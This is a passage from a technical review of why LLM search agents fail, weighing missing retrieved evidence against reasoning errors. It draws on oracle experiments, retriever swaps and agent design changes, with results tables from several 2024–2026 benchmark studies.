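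It is less clear what makes a good series of queries. gpt-oss-120b sent nearly the same query twice in a row on 5.0% of its moves, compared with 1.5% or less for the other models, and repetition was associated with slightly lower odds of finding a gold document on the same question. Switching to a new angle made no difference to those odds. The *Pi-Serini* paper compares GPT-5.5 with Claude Opus 4.7, which cost about the same to run but had very different scores on BrowseComp-Plus. Both sometimes based queries on a guess, and they differed mainly in what they did when the guess turned out to be weak.

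One case from Liu and colleagues shows how a reasoning mistake can lead to missing evidence. The task was to identify a US state from clues and name its state bird, and the correct answer was Idaho's mountain bluebird. One clue said that the state borders a region of a neighbouring country, which GLM 5.1 interpreted as allowing a foreign answer. It settled on Uttarakhand in India, explained away the remaining clues and answered "Himalayan monal". Kimi K2.6 checked candidate states one at a time and answered correctly after 37 searches, compared with GLM's 38. The result was reversed on a question about an author and an audio game. GLM identified the author in 19 turns, while Kimi guessed at games for 90 turns and never found him. Over the whole test, GLM correctly answered 109 questions that Kimi got wrong, and Kimi correctly answered 68 that GLM got wrong.

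A rule that classifies runs by their main mistake would label many such runs differently. *SearchAuditor* (2026), from the same month, attributes only 22.8% of search agents' failures to decisive evidence that was never retrieved, and most of the rest to errors such as mishandled candidates and neglected conditions. Yet the correct answer appeared word for word in the retrieved text in only 25.0% of all its failures. Many of the runs it attributes to poor handling may well have ended without retrieving the answer, so the two results conflict less than their percentages appear to.

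### Searches after the evidence stops arriving

The traces give little support for letting agents search longer as a remedy for missed evidence. Liu and colleagues divided each run into episodes, each consisting of one search and any documents the agent opened before the next. Between 77.5% and 93.6% of episodes added no new evidence document. By its fifth search, an agent had already found about half of the evidence it would have by its 25th.

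Failed runs were 1.9 to 2.9 times as long as successful ones, but on average their last useful search came only 0.6 to 6.7 episodes later. The agents kept searching after that but found nothing new. Over all runs, the median number of episodes after the last useful search was one for GLM 5.1 and 19 for gpt-oss-120b. A limit of 20 episodes would have kept up to 86–92% of each agent's correct answers, assuming the agents gave the same answers when cut short.

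"Nothing new" is slightly harsh, because a search that rules out a wrong candidate counts as waste here. Agents keep searching because they haven't found the answer, so long searches are not the main cause of the failures. But long tails still do harm. Search snippets filled 66–85% of the agents' context, and this build-up was the main reason so many of Tongyi's runs were left unfinished.

### The open web

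The fixed corpus might have produced some of these results, so Liu and colleagues repeated the test with a commercial web search and 200 questions from the original BrowseComp. They report results for the four agents that finished within budget. GLM 5.1 answered 64.0% correctly, DeepSeek V4 Pro 61.5%, Tongyi DeepResearch 42.5% and Qwen3.5 30.5%. Retrieval gaps accounted for 68–88% of errors, a larger share than on the fixed corpus.

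The higher share on the web was measured with a stricter test than finding one gold document, so it doesn't show that evidence is harder to find there. Nobody has marked the gold pages on the web, so a language model judged whether the facts an agent had gathered were jointly sufficient, and any failure without sufficient facts counted as a retrieval gap. The strict count on the fixed corpus is a similar test, and its range of 63–80% overlaps with the range for the web.

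### A small pool of passages

Evidence is much easier to find when the search has already been narrowed. In *PRISM*, Nahid and Rafiei (2025) had GPT-4o choose passages from the small pool that comes with each question, ten in HotpotQA and twenty in MuSiQue. One prompt is for picking the clearly relevant passages, a second for finding any that were left out, and another for writing the answer. The pool contains all the gold passages, so the system can miss them only by not selecting them.

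When the system's answer didn't match the key, it had selected every gold passage in 37% of cases on HotpotQA, 33% on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 53% on MuSiQue (97 of 181). At least one gold passage was therefore missing in most errors on the first two datasets, even though the pool was small and the selector was strong.

The small pools raise the share of errors with complete evidence by making full recall common. Exact-match scoring also raises it, because Nahid and Rafiei counted a correct answer in different words as an error. MuSiQue had the lowest recall of the three datasets (83%, against 91% for the others) but the highest share of errors with complete evidence, presumably because its chains are harder to reason through. On a fourth dataset, MultiHopRAG, which asks about news articles, recall was only 42% and just 13% of errors occurred with complete evidence.

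The system also answered some questions correctly without all the gold passages, least often on MuSiQue, so a missing passage may not be the cause of an error.

### Invented facts that no model can remember

*Evaluating the Search Agent in a Parallel World* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses made-up facts to keep models from answering from memory. Its test, MPW-Bench, has 1,608 questions about real people, clubs and companies in an invented future. One question is whether Manchester United or Borussia Dortmund got more playing time from under-21 players transferred between them in 2026–28. Each question comes with a list of the separate facts needed to answer it, such as a player's date of birth or minutes played. A language model acts as the search engine and returns a fact only in response to a query for that one fact.

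| Model | Accuracy with all facts supplied | Accuracy with own search | Share of facts found | Average searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 91.0% | 18.4% | 12.3% | 1.9 |
| MindWatcher 32B | 85.0% | 38.6% | 34.9% | 8.7 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 83.4% | 7.4% | 5.1% | 3.9 |
| MiniMax-m2.1 | 82.5% | 31.8% | 28.3% | 10.9 |
| GPT-5 | not tested | 33.2% | 19.2% | 8.6 |

Qwen3-32B was the best model at using a complete set of facts but one of the weaker ones at collecting them. It stopped after about two searches, although the limit was 32 turns. Early stopping was common, and no model in the table found much more than a third of the facts on average. When the instructions explained how to ask for one fact at a time, Qwen3-32B found 24.0% of the facts and answered 27.2% of the questions correctly, but it still made fewer than three searches.

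Additional searches brought diminishing returns. In long runs by GPT-5 and MindWatcher, the number of new facts per search fell sharply over the first three searches. MiniMax-m2.1 persisted longer, but the share of its searches that found any fact fell from about 23% at the start to 13% after 28 searches.

The missing facts in this test are "unasked" in Wei and colleagues' sense, since the right query would generally have returned them. The test's main weakness as evidence about real searches is that its search engine returns noise by design when a query combines two facts, while an ordinary search engine may well answer such a query. Missing facts also didn't always lead to wrong answers. On the hardest questions, GPT-5 found 8.4% of the facts but still answered correctly 22.1% of the time, perhaps because a question with two possible answers is easy to guess.

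### When rewording the query does not help

In *ScholarCatalyst*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest counterexample to the argument that agents mostly need better queries. They asked 184 researchers which earlier papers had advanced, or could have advanced, 207 of their own computer science projects. Systems then had to find those papers in a corpus of about 191,000, given only the research question as it stood at the start of the project. The test measures retrieval alone because systems don't have to answer the question.

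A GPT-4.1 agent's searches returned 46% of the credited papers, and its final top twenty included about 41%. The agent therefore missed far more papers because no search returned them than because it did not select them. Its first search, which used the question as written, returned two thirds of the credited papers it found.

Kim and colleagues then had GPT-4.1 rewrite the questions. Adding detail raised the share of papers in the top twenty from 40% to 44% for broad questions but lowered it from 42% to 37% for narrower ones. Searching with invented abstracts of the papers being sought cut the share to 23% or less for both kinds of question. The papers that researchers had rejected were at least as similar to the question as the ones they credited, so a retriever that ranks by similarity had little basis for telling them apart.

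A longer list of results would have helped somewhat. The agent received only ten results per search, while the retriever's top 100 for the original question contained 70% of the credited papers. The other 30% ranked below the top 100, and the agent placed only 4% of those in its top twenty.

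## Experiments that hand the model the evidence

A failed trace can show that the search missed a document, but not whether the model would have answered correctly with it. An oracle condition tests this by skipping the search and putting the gold passages straight into the model's input. If the passages are sufficient, no evidence is missing, so any wrong answers must come from faulty reasoning, a bad answer key or a grading mistake. The model's score in this condition estimates $a_1$, its accuracy when the evidence is complete. The difference between this score and the same model's score when it searches estimates how much a perfect search would raise the score.

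### BrowseComp-Plus without the search

Chen and colleagues ran this test on two models from 2025, giving each one all the evidence documents for the 830 questions in BrowseComp-Plus.

| Model | No documents | Own search | All evidence documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 35.4% | 93.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.0% | 10.4% | 83.3% |

The search column uses Qwen3-Embedding-8B, the best retriever in the study. GPT-4.1 got about 536 questions wrong when it searched and 54 wrong when it had the documents. So at least 482 of its 536 failures (90%) were on questions it could answer from the right documents. For Qwen3-32B, the figure is at least 605 of 744 (81%). Annotators reviewed GPT-4.1's 54 errors and confirmed that the documents contained the answers to those questions. Qwen3-32B had 139 errors left, but in 50 of them the documents were too long for its context window, so it still lacked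 some of the evidence.

These figures alone don't show whether the searching models never found the evidence or found it and overlooked it, but the accuracy formula allows a rough check. If GPT-4.1 used the evidence it found as well as the evidence it was handed, its 35.4% accuracy would imply that it had complete evidence on about 35% of questions. Its searches returned 37% of the evidence documents on average. For Qwen3-32B, which made less than one search per question, the implied share of questions with complete evidence is 11%, and the measured recall is 8%. Average recall is a different measure from that share, but if the models had often found the evidence and not used it, recall should be well above the implied share. This is good evidence that both models failed mostly because their searches didn't return the documents.

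The high score is weaker evidence that a better retriever would fix the problem, because supplying the documents also leaves the model with less reasoning to do. A BrowseComp question describes its subject through several clues, and a searching agent has to work out which of many candidates fits them. The evidence documents are all about the right candidate. GLM 5.1, which followed a clue about a US state to India, could hardly have made that mistake if it had been given documents about Idaho. The searching models also saw only the first 512 tokens of each result. GPT-4.1 graded all the answers, including its own, but GPT-4o scored 87.5% in the similar test by Liu and colleagues, which suggests that the high score is not specific to one model or grader.

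### A search that beats the gold passages

Astaraki, Arshi Saloot and colleagues (2026), in *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence*, found that all eleven model configurations they tested did better with an iterative search than with the gold passages, so the gold passages did not set a ceiling on performance. They used 1,186 chemistry questions of one to four hops, built from research preprints, Wikipedia and the chemical database PubChem. Each model answered from memory, then from the gold passages, then with an iterative search.

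The first search uses the question as its query and returns ten passages. The model then writes a partial answer and either sends a new query or finishes, with a limit of five searches. At each step it sees the ten newest passages and up to two from each earlier step. Some of the results are below, along with those from a fourth condition that the team ran on three configurations.

| Model | From memory | Gold passages | Gold passages, told to reason step by step | Iterative search |
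|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.3% | 56.3% | 78.1% | 82.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, standard | 37.5% | 68.1% | 81.5% | 84.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning | 39.8% | 73.3% | 83.2% | 86.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40.0% | 73.9% | not tested | 87.7% |
| GPT-5 | 45.1% | 71.7% | not tested | 80.9% |
| Mistral Large | 32.3% | 72.6% | not tested | 75.3% |
| Average of all eleven | 37.2% | 69.1% | not tested | 80.9% |

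Searching raised GPT-4o's accuracy the most, by 25.6 points over being given the gold passages, and Mistral Large's the least, by 2.7 points. But most of GPT-4o's gain came from writing out intermediate steps rather than from the search itself. Given the gold passages, it wrote ten tokens on average, only enough for an answer, whereas searching made it write out queries and partial answers. When told to reason step by step over the same gold passages, it gained 21.8 points, closing 85% of the gap. The same instruction closed about 80% of the gap for the two Claude 3.7 configurations.

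That leaves searching with an advantage of 3 to 4 points. Astaraki and colleagues attribute it to the evidence arriving in stages, which they think spares the model from handling everything at once. Overload seems an unlikely explanation, since a gold passage averages 188 tokens and even a four-hop question comes with only about 750, while the searching model had up to 18 passages of 220 words each in view.

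A simpler possibility is that the search supplied useful text that the gold set lacks. The questions describe chemicals indirectly, for example as species "known for forming robust Schiff base complexes", and a passage outside the gold set might explain such a description or state the answer more plainly. All eleven configurations failed on 73 questions when they had the gold passages but on only 21 when they searched, which would make sense if the gold passages were not enough for some of those 73. Giving the models the gold passages one hop at a time, with no other text, would distinguish between the two explanations, but the team didn't try this.

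When they searched, the models also missed some questions they had answered correctly without searching. Mistral Large solved 13.8% of the questions only by searching, but its net gain was 2.7 points, so it must have missed about 11% of the questions that it had answered correctly from the gold passages. On average, the models that searched missed 6.7% of the questions they had answered correctly from memory.

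Gold-passage accuracy therefore depends on how the model is prompted and on what the annotators left out, so it is not a ceiling. If we had taken 56.3% as $a_1$ for GPT-4o on these questions, we would have attributed to faulty reasoning hundreds of errors that one extra instruction removes.

### Composition failure

Astaraki and colleagues also had a language model audit the search runs, and its labels suggest that faulty reasoning is the main cause of error. It labelled a wrong answer a "composition failure" if the correct entity or claim appeared in the retrieved text. The answering model may have picked a different entity, given a vague paraphrase or merged several entities into one. The share of wrong answers with this label averaged 87.3% and ranged from 71.8% for GPT-5 (163 of 227) to 95.6% for Mistral Large (280 of 293). The denominators match each model's number of wrong answers on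 all 1,186 questions, although the paper says this analysis covers only questions the model couldn't answer from memory.

Like the any-passage rule, the definition requires the answer to appear in the text but not the other facts in the chain. The team therefore also counted only the composition failures in which the search had covered every hop, which came to 58.6%. This too is a share of all wrong answers. The failure rate of runs with complete evidence was much lower, at about 22% on questions the models couldn't answer from memory. On those questions, the models were right 77.9% of the time when the search had covered every hop and 49.2% of the time when at least one hop was missing.

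In 28.7% of wrong answers (87.3% minus 58.6%), the retrieved text contained the answer but was missing a hop. The strict rule would classify these as missing evidence. The accuracy formula gives a similar total. About 16% of runs missed a hop, which, with the two accuracies above, means missing evidence accounts for roughly 30% of wrong answers. Perfect coverage would add about 5 points of accuracy, and perfect use of the evidence would add about 19.

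On this chemistry test, faulty reasoning causes most of the errors under both the strict and the loose rule for attributing them. This doesn't conflict with the BrowseComp-Plus result, because the chemistry search found much more of the needed evidence. It used an embedding model trained on chemistry texts and covered every hop in 84% of runs, while GPT-4.1's searches on BrowseComp-Plus found little more than a third of the evidence it needed.

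The labels still set a low bar for successful retrieval. The auditing model counted a hop as covered if any retrieved snippet mentioned its key entity or relationship, even if the snippet didn't state the needed fact. Some answers labeled as composition failures might also deserve partial credit. One question asked for a field of study, and the reference answer was "uranium chemistry". The model had retrieved a sentence using that phrase but answered "actinide chemistry", the broader field. The researchers don't report checking the auditor's labels against human ones.

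### Distractors and long inputs

Gold passages are also short and free of the distracting text that a real search returns. In *Retrieval-Infused Reasoning Sandbox*, Ying, Wang and colleagues (2026) added the difficulties of real retrieval one at a time and measured how each affected performance. Their benchmark, DeR2, has questions that doctoral students wrote from theoretical papers published between 2023 and 2025. Each question comes with a list of the concepts needed to answer it, documents that explain those concepts, and distracting documents on the same topic.

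| What the model receives | Average of 14 models | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 55.9% | 65.8% | 64.2% |
| Question and concepts | 75.4% | 83.8% | 80.9% |
| Question and relevant documents | 62.9% | 71.4% | 68.3% |
| Question, relevant documents and distractors | 51.2% | 71.1% | 53.7% |

Replacing the list of concepts with documents that explain them lowered scores by 12.5 points on average, and adding distractors lowered them by another 11.7. Twelve of the 14 models did worse with the full set of documents than with no documents. GPT-5.2's score barely fell when distractors were added, so sensitivity to distractors is not inherent to language models.

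Ying and colleagues call the whole drop from concepts to full documents "retrieval loss", but the experiment involves no search, so the drop mostly reflects reasoning failures. In a sample of 50 wrong answers from each of five models, which were given only relevant documents, an average of 34 per model had reasoning that omitted a core concept. Someone who read only that reasoning might well conclude that the search had missed the concept.

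Missing evidence may still explain some of the loss. The team cut long inputs to their first and last 15,000 characters so that every model could process them, and the theorem needed to answer a question can easily be in the middle of a theoretical paper. The 24.6% error rate with the concepts supplied is also partly a result of selection, because the question writers kept a question only if a test model failed it at least once in three tries even with the concepts.

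Xia (2026), in *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, compared a similar set of conditions on small open models, with the same questions, prompts and scoring throughout. The models received no evidence, the full context, a few retrieved chunks, or only the gold passages. Xia then calculated how much of the benefit of the gold passages each of the middle conditions recovered,

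$$R_c = \frac{S_c - S_{\text{no}}}{S_{\text{oracle}} - S_{\text{no}}}$$

where $S$ is the score in each condition. If a model scores 0.2 with no evidence, 0.8 with the gold passages and 0.5 with retrieved chunks, retrieval has recovered half of the benefit. The measure makes sense only if the gold passages help. For about a quarter of the groups of HotpotQA questions they didn't, and Xia left those groups out.

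The scores for three models on HotpotQA are below. They are F1 scores, which give partial credit for overlapping words.

| Model | No evidence | Full context | Three retrieved chunks | Gold passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.24 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.30 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| Gemma3-12B | 0.29 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.79 |

The full context contains all the gold passages plus distractors. The distractors lowered these models' scores by 0.03 to 0.12, and using a keyword retriever to cut the context to three chunks lowered them by a further 0.11 to 0.14. Missing passages therefore seem to have lowered scores more than distractors did, at least with a weak retriever. Xia found that stronger retrievers narrowed the gap but did not reverse it.

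On synthetic documents, the order was reversed. The retriever found the evidence easily, and all three models scored much higher with the retrieved chunks (0.85 to 0.99) than with the full context (0.51 to 0.54). Qwen2.5-14B also scored higher with the retrieved chunks (0.98) than with the gold passages (0.90), another case in which the gold passages did not produce the highest score.

The benefit of the evidence also fell sharply as the synthetic documents grew longer. Qwen2.5-14B recovered 99.9% of the benefit at 4,000 tokens, 60% at 8,000, 30% at 16,000 and 16% at 32,000. These figures are suspiciously regular, and the software may have cut the inputs. Xia placed the evidence at ten evenly spaced positions, so if the models had received only about the last 4,800 tokens of each input, they would have seen the evidence in about 60%, 30% and 15% of cases at the three longer lengths. All three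 models came close to those figures, and at 32,000 tokens they did best when the evidence was near the end. However, Xia had set the context window to 32,768 tokens, which should have prevented truncation, so the models may have ignored the earlier text instead. In that case, the results look like strong evidence that short oracle tests overstate how well a model uses evidence. If the inputs were cut, the experiment measured the effect of missing evidence rather than poor use of it.

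### Sufficient context

All these experiments assume that the gold passages are enough to answer the question. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposed a way to check that. A context is sufficient if someone could use the information in it to give a plausible, definite answer. If the question is which country Ali lives in, a text that says only that he lives in Paris is insufficient, because there is also a Paris in Texas. The text becomes sufficient if it adds that he took a train from Paris to Marseille at the weekend. The reader may combine up to four facts but may not assume a link that the text doesn't state.

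The definition doesn't refer to the correct answer, so a rater can apply it to questions that have no answer key. Given one worked example, Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, applied the definition to 115 test cases and agreed with human labels on 93% of them. Checking whether the known answer appears in the text matched the human labels on 81%.

The rater labelled the context insufficient for 55.4% of a sample of MuSiQue questions. This is surprising, because each question comes with 20 paragraphs that are supposed to include all the gold ones. If the rater is right, models given the gold passages on MuSiQue often still lack enough evidence, and some of the "reasoning failures" in such tests are really caused by missing evidence. But the 115 cases used to test the rater came from four other datasets, so it may be bad at following MuSiQue's longer chains of reasoning. Oracle results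 on MuSiQue deserve some caution until people have checked a sample of these labels.

Joren and colleagues then sorted models' answers by whether the context was sufficient to answer the question. The proprietary Gemini, GPT and Claude models usually answered correctly when it was, but often gave a wrong answer instead of declining when it wasn't. Open models from the Llama, Mistral and Gemma families often answered wrongly or declined even with sufficient context. All of these models are long out of date, so the rates are mostly of historical interest.

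A missing-evidence failure thus occurs when the search misses a document and the model answers anyway. A model that declined whenever its context was insufficient would have no such failures, however bad its search, though it would leave many questions unanswered. Joren and colleagues tried a mild version of this, in which a small model used the sufficiency rating and the main model's confidence to decide whether the main model should answer. Among the questions the main model answered, this raised the share it got right by 2–10%.

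Declining every time would also lose correct answers. The strongest models were right 35–62% of the time with insufficient context, and many of these correct answers remained after the team removed questions that the models could answer with no context. The chemistry models, at 49.2% with a hop missing, fall in the same range. Partial context evidently helps a model guess or fill in the rest from memory, so $a_0$ can be far above the 5% used in the worked examples for the accuracy formula.

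### Pages found but not opened

An out-of-date web page can be sufficient under this definition and still lead to a wrong answer. In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) studied this problem with 225 facts that changed after the models' training ended, such as football transfers, company results and drug labels. They tested GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models, with its own web search. They also gave Luna and six open-weight configurations the same ten saved search results for each fact, which always included the page with the current value.

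In one run with its own search, Luna had to check whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. Enrique Lores had taken over five months earlier, but Luna searched once, opened none of the 18 results and said yes, citing an old article on PayPal's website.

Luna opened no page in 53.6% of the runs in which it searched the web. With the saved results, the share ranged from 2.6% for gpt-oss-120b to 76.0% for qwen3-8b. The models still answered 86–95% of plain questions correctly, because search snippets often contain the answer. But 6.4% of answers based on snippets alone were out of date, compared with 1.3% of answers that cited a page the model had opened. For open models' answers about sports facts, the figures were 20.2% (53 of 262) and 2.1% (1 of 48).

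Weaker models such as qwen3-8b skip pages more often and might make more mistakes anyway, so these comparisons don't show that skipping the page caused the errors. Walters and colleagues therefore ran an oracle test on 50 athletes who had changed clubs. Each model judged a claim naming the old club, given either no evidence, the athlete's Wikipedia page in the prompt, or search results that included the page. The table shows how often each model wrongly accepted the claim.

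| Evidence | gemma-4-31b | gpt-oss-20b | qwen3-8b |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 of 50 | 5 of 30 | 1 of 50 |
| Page in the prompt | 0 of 50 | 1 of 50 | 8 of 49 |
| Page among the search results | 14 of 50 | 11 of 47 | 16 of 49 |

Supplying the page removed nearly all the errors for gemma-4-31b and gpt-oss-20b. The gemma model had opened no page in any of its 14 failures, although the right page was in the search results every time. A script that checks search results would therefore classify all 14 as reasoning failures, while one that checks opened pages would classify them as missing evidence. The oracle test supports the second classification, since the model made no such errors once it had the page. However, the snippets alone contained the current club for 72% of the sports facts, so in some of these cases the model had probably received the right answer and not used it.

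Oddly, qwen3-8b accepted the old club only once in 50 tries with no evidence, but 8 times in 49 when given a page that named the new one. The models could reply that they were unable to verify a claim, and qwen3-8b may have done that when it had no evidence. Having a source perhaps made it more likely to give a definite answer, whether or not it had read the source properly.

Walters and colleagues gave three open models prompts that stated a player's old club as fact, followed by the current Wikipedia page and a question asking for the player's club. At each layer, they estimated how strongly the model favoured each club as its next word. In qwen3-8b's failures, the new club led in the upper layers until the old one overtook it in the last few. The same happened in gpt-oss-20b, while in gemma-4-31b the old club led throughout. Even in the failures, the page raised the new club's score in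 all three models, but it lowered the old club's score far less than in the successful cases, and in gemma-4-31b not at all. These measurements don't show what caused the failures, and the prompts were unusually hard because they asserted the wrong answer.

Some failures of this kind may come from the model losing track of the task. In a separate test, models had to find the one outdated fact in a short list. Repeating the full instructions after each page the model opened corrected 41 of 157 failures (26%), with the search results and pages unchanged.

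## Experiments that change the search and keep the model fixed

Giving a model the gold passages removes the search and much of the work of choosing which candidate to pursue. A less drastic experiment is to keep the model fixed, change one part of the search, and compare the answers. If a change that affects only what the agent finds turns a wrong answer into a right one, missing evidence was at least part of the cause.

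### Swapping the retriever

Chen and colleagues tested the same agents with two retrievers on BrowseComp-Plus, with each search returning five documents. BM25, the standard keyword method, scores a document by the query words it contains, giving rare words more weight and adjusting for the document's length. Qwen3-Embedding-8B is an embedding model with eight billion parameters. Each cell below gives the figure for BM25, then for Qwen3-Embedding-8B. Recall is the share of evidence documents that the agent's searches returned.

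| Agent | Accuracy | Recall | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9% / 70.1% | 61.7% / 79.0% | 23.2 / 21.7 |
| o3 | 49.3% / 63.5% | 56.6% / 73.2% | 25.9 / 24.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 28.7% / 42.9% | 35.5% / 52.6% | 19.5 / 18.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.0% / 28.7% | 22.8% / 35.3% | 7.4 / 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5% / 36.1% | 23.0% / 50.8% | 11.2 / 10.2 |

GPT-5 answered 464 of the 830 questions correctly with BM25 and 582 with the embedding model. The better retriever removed a net 118 of GPT-5's 366 errors, about a third, with slightly fewer searches. For all five agents, accuracy rose by 0.7 to 0.9 points for each additional point of recall. GPT-5 could answer 26.2% of the questions without searching, but memory can't explain the gain, because the model was the same in both runs.

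These results count against Liu and colleagues' conclusion that retrieval gaps come from the queries and not the retriever, although queries do matter a great deal. When Chen and colleagues used the whole question as a single query, BM25's top 100 results contained 4.7% of the evidence documents. GPT-5's own BM25 searches returned at most about 116 documents per question and found 61.7%. With Qwen3-Embedding-8B, the corresponding figures were 47.7% and 79.0%. GPT-5's better queries made up for much of BM25's weakness, but not all of it. Better tuning of BM25, as in the *Pi-Serini* paper, might have narrowed the remaining gap.

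Newer results on this test are much higher. Vuong, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *CORE*, compared three harnesses using the same model and embedding index. Their own harness, CORE, fetches 300 candidate passages and reranks them by comparing individual tokens. It shows the agent only the most relevant snippet from each of the top ten. The agent can ask for the surrounding text, and the harness doesn't repeat snippets it has already shown.

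OpenAI's GPT-5.4 answered 84.7% of the BrowseComp-Plus questions correctly with the Tongyi DeepResearch harness, 91.5% with the OpenResearcher harness and 94.9% with the CORE harness. Recall also rose, from 81.5% to 89.6% and 94.5%. With the same index, the model gave 127 wrong answers in the Tongyi harness and 42 in CORE.

Better coverage may not explain all of the improvement. In a separate test with the Tongyi DeepResearch model, accuracy was 62.6% with embedding search alone, 70.8% with reranking and snippets, and 80.1% with the full harness. Shorter results give the model less irrelevant text to read, so they may help it use the evidence as well as find it. Recall was lower on harder searches. On BrowseComp-Wikipedia, a set of 232 questions over six million articles, GPT-5.4 with CORE found 57.9% of the labelled documents and answered 51.3% of the questions correctly.

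### A register of open sub-questions

Wei and colleagues tested whether the original retriever could have returned the missing passages for a better query, which swapping the retriever can't show. They kept the retriever, corpus and model fixed and changed only what the agent searched for, by adding a "requirement register" (the checklist of open sub-questions from the North Star example) to the A-RAG agent running on GPT-4o-mini.

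The agent first searches with the question itself. GPT-4o-mini reads the results and writes a list of sub-questions, marking one as the current target. After each search, it adds notes to the list and marks a sub-question as resolved if the evidence seems sufficient, or retires it if the evidence contradicts its premise. Ordinary software prevents sub-questions from being dropped unnoticed and preserves the record of supporting passages. The agent answers when no sub-questions remain open, or when it runs out of search rounds or text.

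Answering one MuSiQue question requires finding the day of a feast in a particular city, where the only music company larger than the record label of *Vilaiyaadu Mankatha* has its headquarters. With the register, the agent identified the label as Sony Music, the larger company as Universal Music Group and the city as Santa Monica. It then searched for that city's feast and correctly answered May 4. Plain A-RAG searched for "feast", "city" and "day" before identifying the city. It read 19 chunks over 13 rounds and reported that the feast was not explicitly mentioned.

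The register doesn't change what a given query returns. So if plain A-RAG misses a passage and the agent finds it with the register on the same question, some query could have returned it all along, and the passage was unasked. A passage that is still missing with the register may be unreachable, or the agent may have issued the wrong queries again, and nobody can try every possible query to find out which.

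The table shows the causes of wrong answers on 1,000 MuSiQue questions, with and without the register, for two embedding models.

| Label | MiniLM, plain A-RAG | MiniLM, with register | Qwen3-0.6B, plain A-RAG | Qwen3-0.6B, with register |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing evidence | 382 | 234 | 383 | 274 |
| Reasoning error | 52 | 138 | 45 | 121 |
| Gave up | 36 | 70 | 69 | 99 |
| Judge error | 81 | 91 | 80 | 78 |
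| All wrong answers | 551 | 533 | 577 | 572 |

Missing-evidence failures fell by 148 with MiniLM and 109 with Qwen3, but total errors fell by only 18 and 5. The MiniLM total is uncertain because the 50.2% accuracy that Wei and colleagues report for the register agent implies 498 errors, not 533, a mismatch they acknowledge. If 498 is correct, total errors fell by 53, still far less than missing-evidence failures.

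Wei and colleagues conclude that once the search finds more of the evidence, the main difficulty becomes judging whether it is sufficient. GPT-4o-mini makes this judgement and often marks a sub-question as resolved too early. Abstentions also rose, probably because the agent can see what is still unresolved and is instructed to state any remaining uncertainty when its budget runs out. The agent also uses up that budget faster with the register, retrieving 7,161 tokens per MuSiQue question compared with 5,015 without it. For a user, "not found" may be better than a wrong name, although both count as errors here.

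Part of the rise in reasoning errors comes from the labelling rule, which counts premature answers as reasoning errors for the register agent but generally as missing evidence for plain A-RAG. The published counts don't separate premature answers from reasoning errors on complete evidence, but a rough calculation shows how much the rule could matter. If the register left the number of complete-evidence errors unchanged, at 52 with MiniLM and 45 with Qwen3, the other 86 and 76 reasoning errors would be premature answers that lacked a passage. Counting them as missing evidence, as for plain A-RAG, would shrink the fall in missing-evidence errors from 148 to 62 with MiniLM and from 109 to 33 with Qwen3. If every abstention also lacked evidence, total failures without full evidence would have fallen from 418 to 390 with MiniLM and from 452 to 449 with Qwen3.

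This is probably too pessimistic, since an agent that finds complete evidence more often also has more chances to misuse it. But the fall from 382 to 234 can't be taken as the number of searches the register repaired, because the two agents also failed on different questions, as Wei and colleagues point out. Counting the questions on which only the register agent found the missing passage would give a firm minimum for the unasked share.

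Accuracy on 2WikiMultiHopQA is better evidence that the register helps, because it doesn't depend on these labels. It rose from 59.8% to 74.3% with MiniLM and from 55.2% to 68.3% with Qwen3. With MiniLM, the agent retrieved about the same amount of text with and without the register, so reading more doesn't explain the gain. On MuSiQue, accuracy rose by 5.3 points with MiniLM and 0.5 with Qwen3. Much of the 5.3-point gain may come from writing the initial list, since a version that never updated it still scored 3.4 points above plain A-RAG.

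### Adding only the missing paragraphs

Recovering missing evidence can also fail to correct an error, because the model still has to use that evidence. *Evidence-Inference Reconstruction* (2026) tests this step separately on 1,248 wrong answers for which the model's evidence omitted supporting paragraphs. The researchers added those paragraphs and repeated the final answer call, without showing the model its earlier answer or the correct one.

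The new answer matched the key exactly in 335 cases (26.8%). Repeating the call with the old evidence fixed only 17 (1.4%), so chance variation between calls explains little of the gain. Under the strict rule, all 1,248 errors count as missing evidence, but supplying the evidence fixed only about a quarter of them. Exact matching probably understates the benefit, because the average F1 score, which gives partial credit, rose from 21 to 50.

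### Making the agent read before it answers

An agent can retrieve the right document but never open it. When Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 a tool for reading whole documents, with the retriever unchanged, its accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus rose from 35.4% to 43.6%. GPT-4.1 opened about two documents per question, while Qwen3-32B opened about one for every four questions and gained 1.3 percentage points.

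In *Before Reasoning Can Fail*, Roh and Han (2026) tested READ-GATE, a rule that rejects an answer if the agent has searched but not opened any passage, and tells the agent to read a promising one first. They collected 12,000 runs, covering four set-ups on the same 1,000 questions from each of HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue. Only one set-up used the gate, with GPT-5-mini at its minimal reasoning setting, so the estimate of the gate's effect comes from 3,000 runs with it and 3,000 matching runs without it.

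| | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered without reading, out of 1,000 | 215 | 261 | 617 |
| Accuracy on those questions without the gate | 58.1% | 42.1% | 22.5% |
| Gain on the same questions with the gate | 14.9 points | 19.9 points | 14.9 points |

The gains of 14.9 to 19.9 points apply only to questions where the agent would have skipped reading. Over all 1,000 questions in each dataset, the gate raised accuracy by 3.2 to 9.4 points. Most of the errors made without reading remained. On MuSiQue, for example, GPT-5-mini had made about 478 such errors, and the gate fixed a net 92 of them. The gate requires only one read, but these questions need at least two linked facts.

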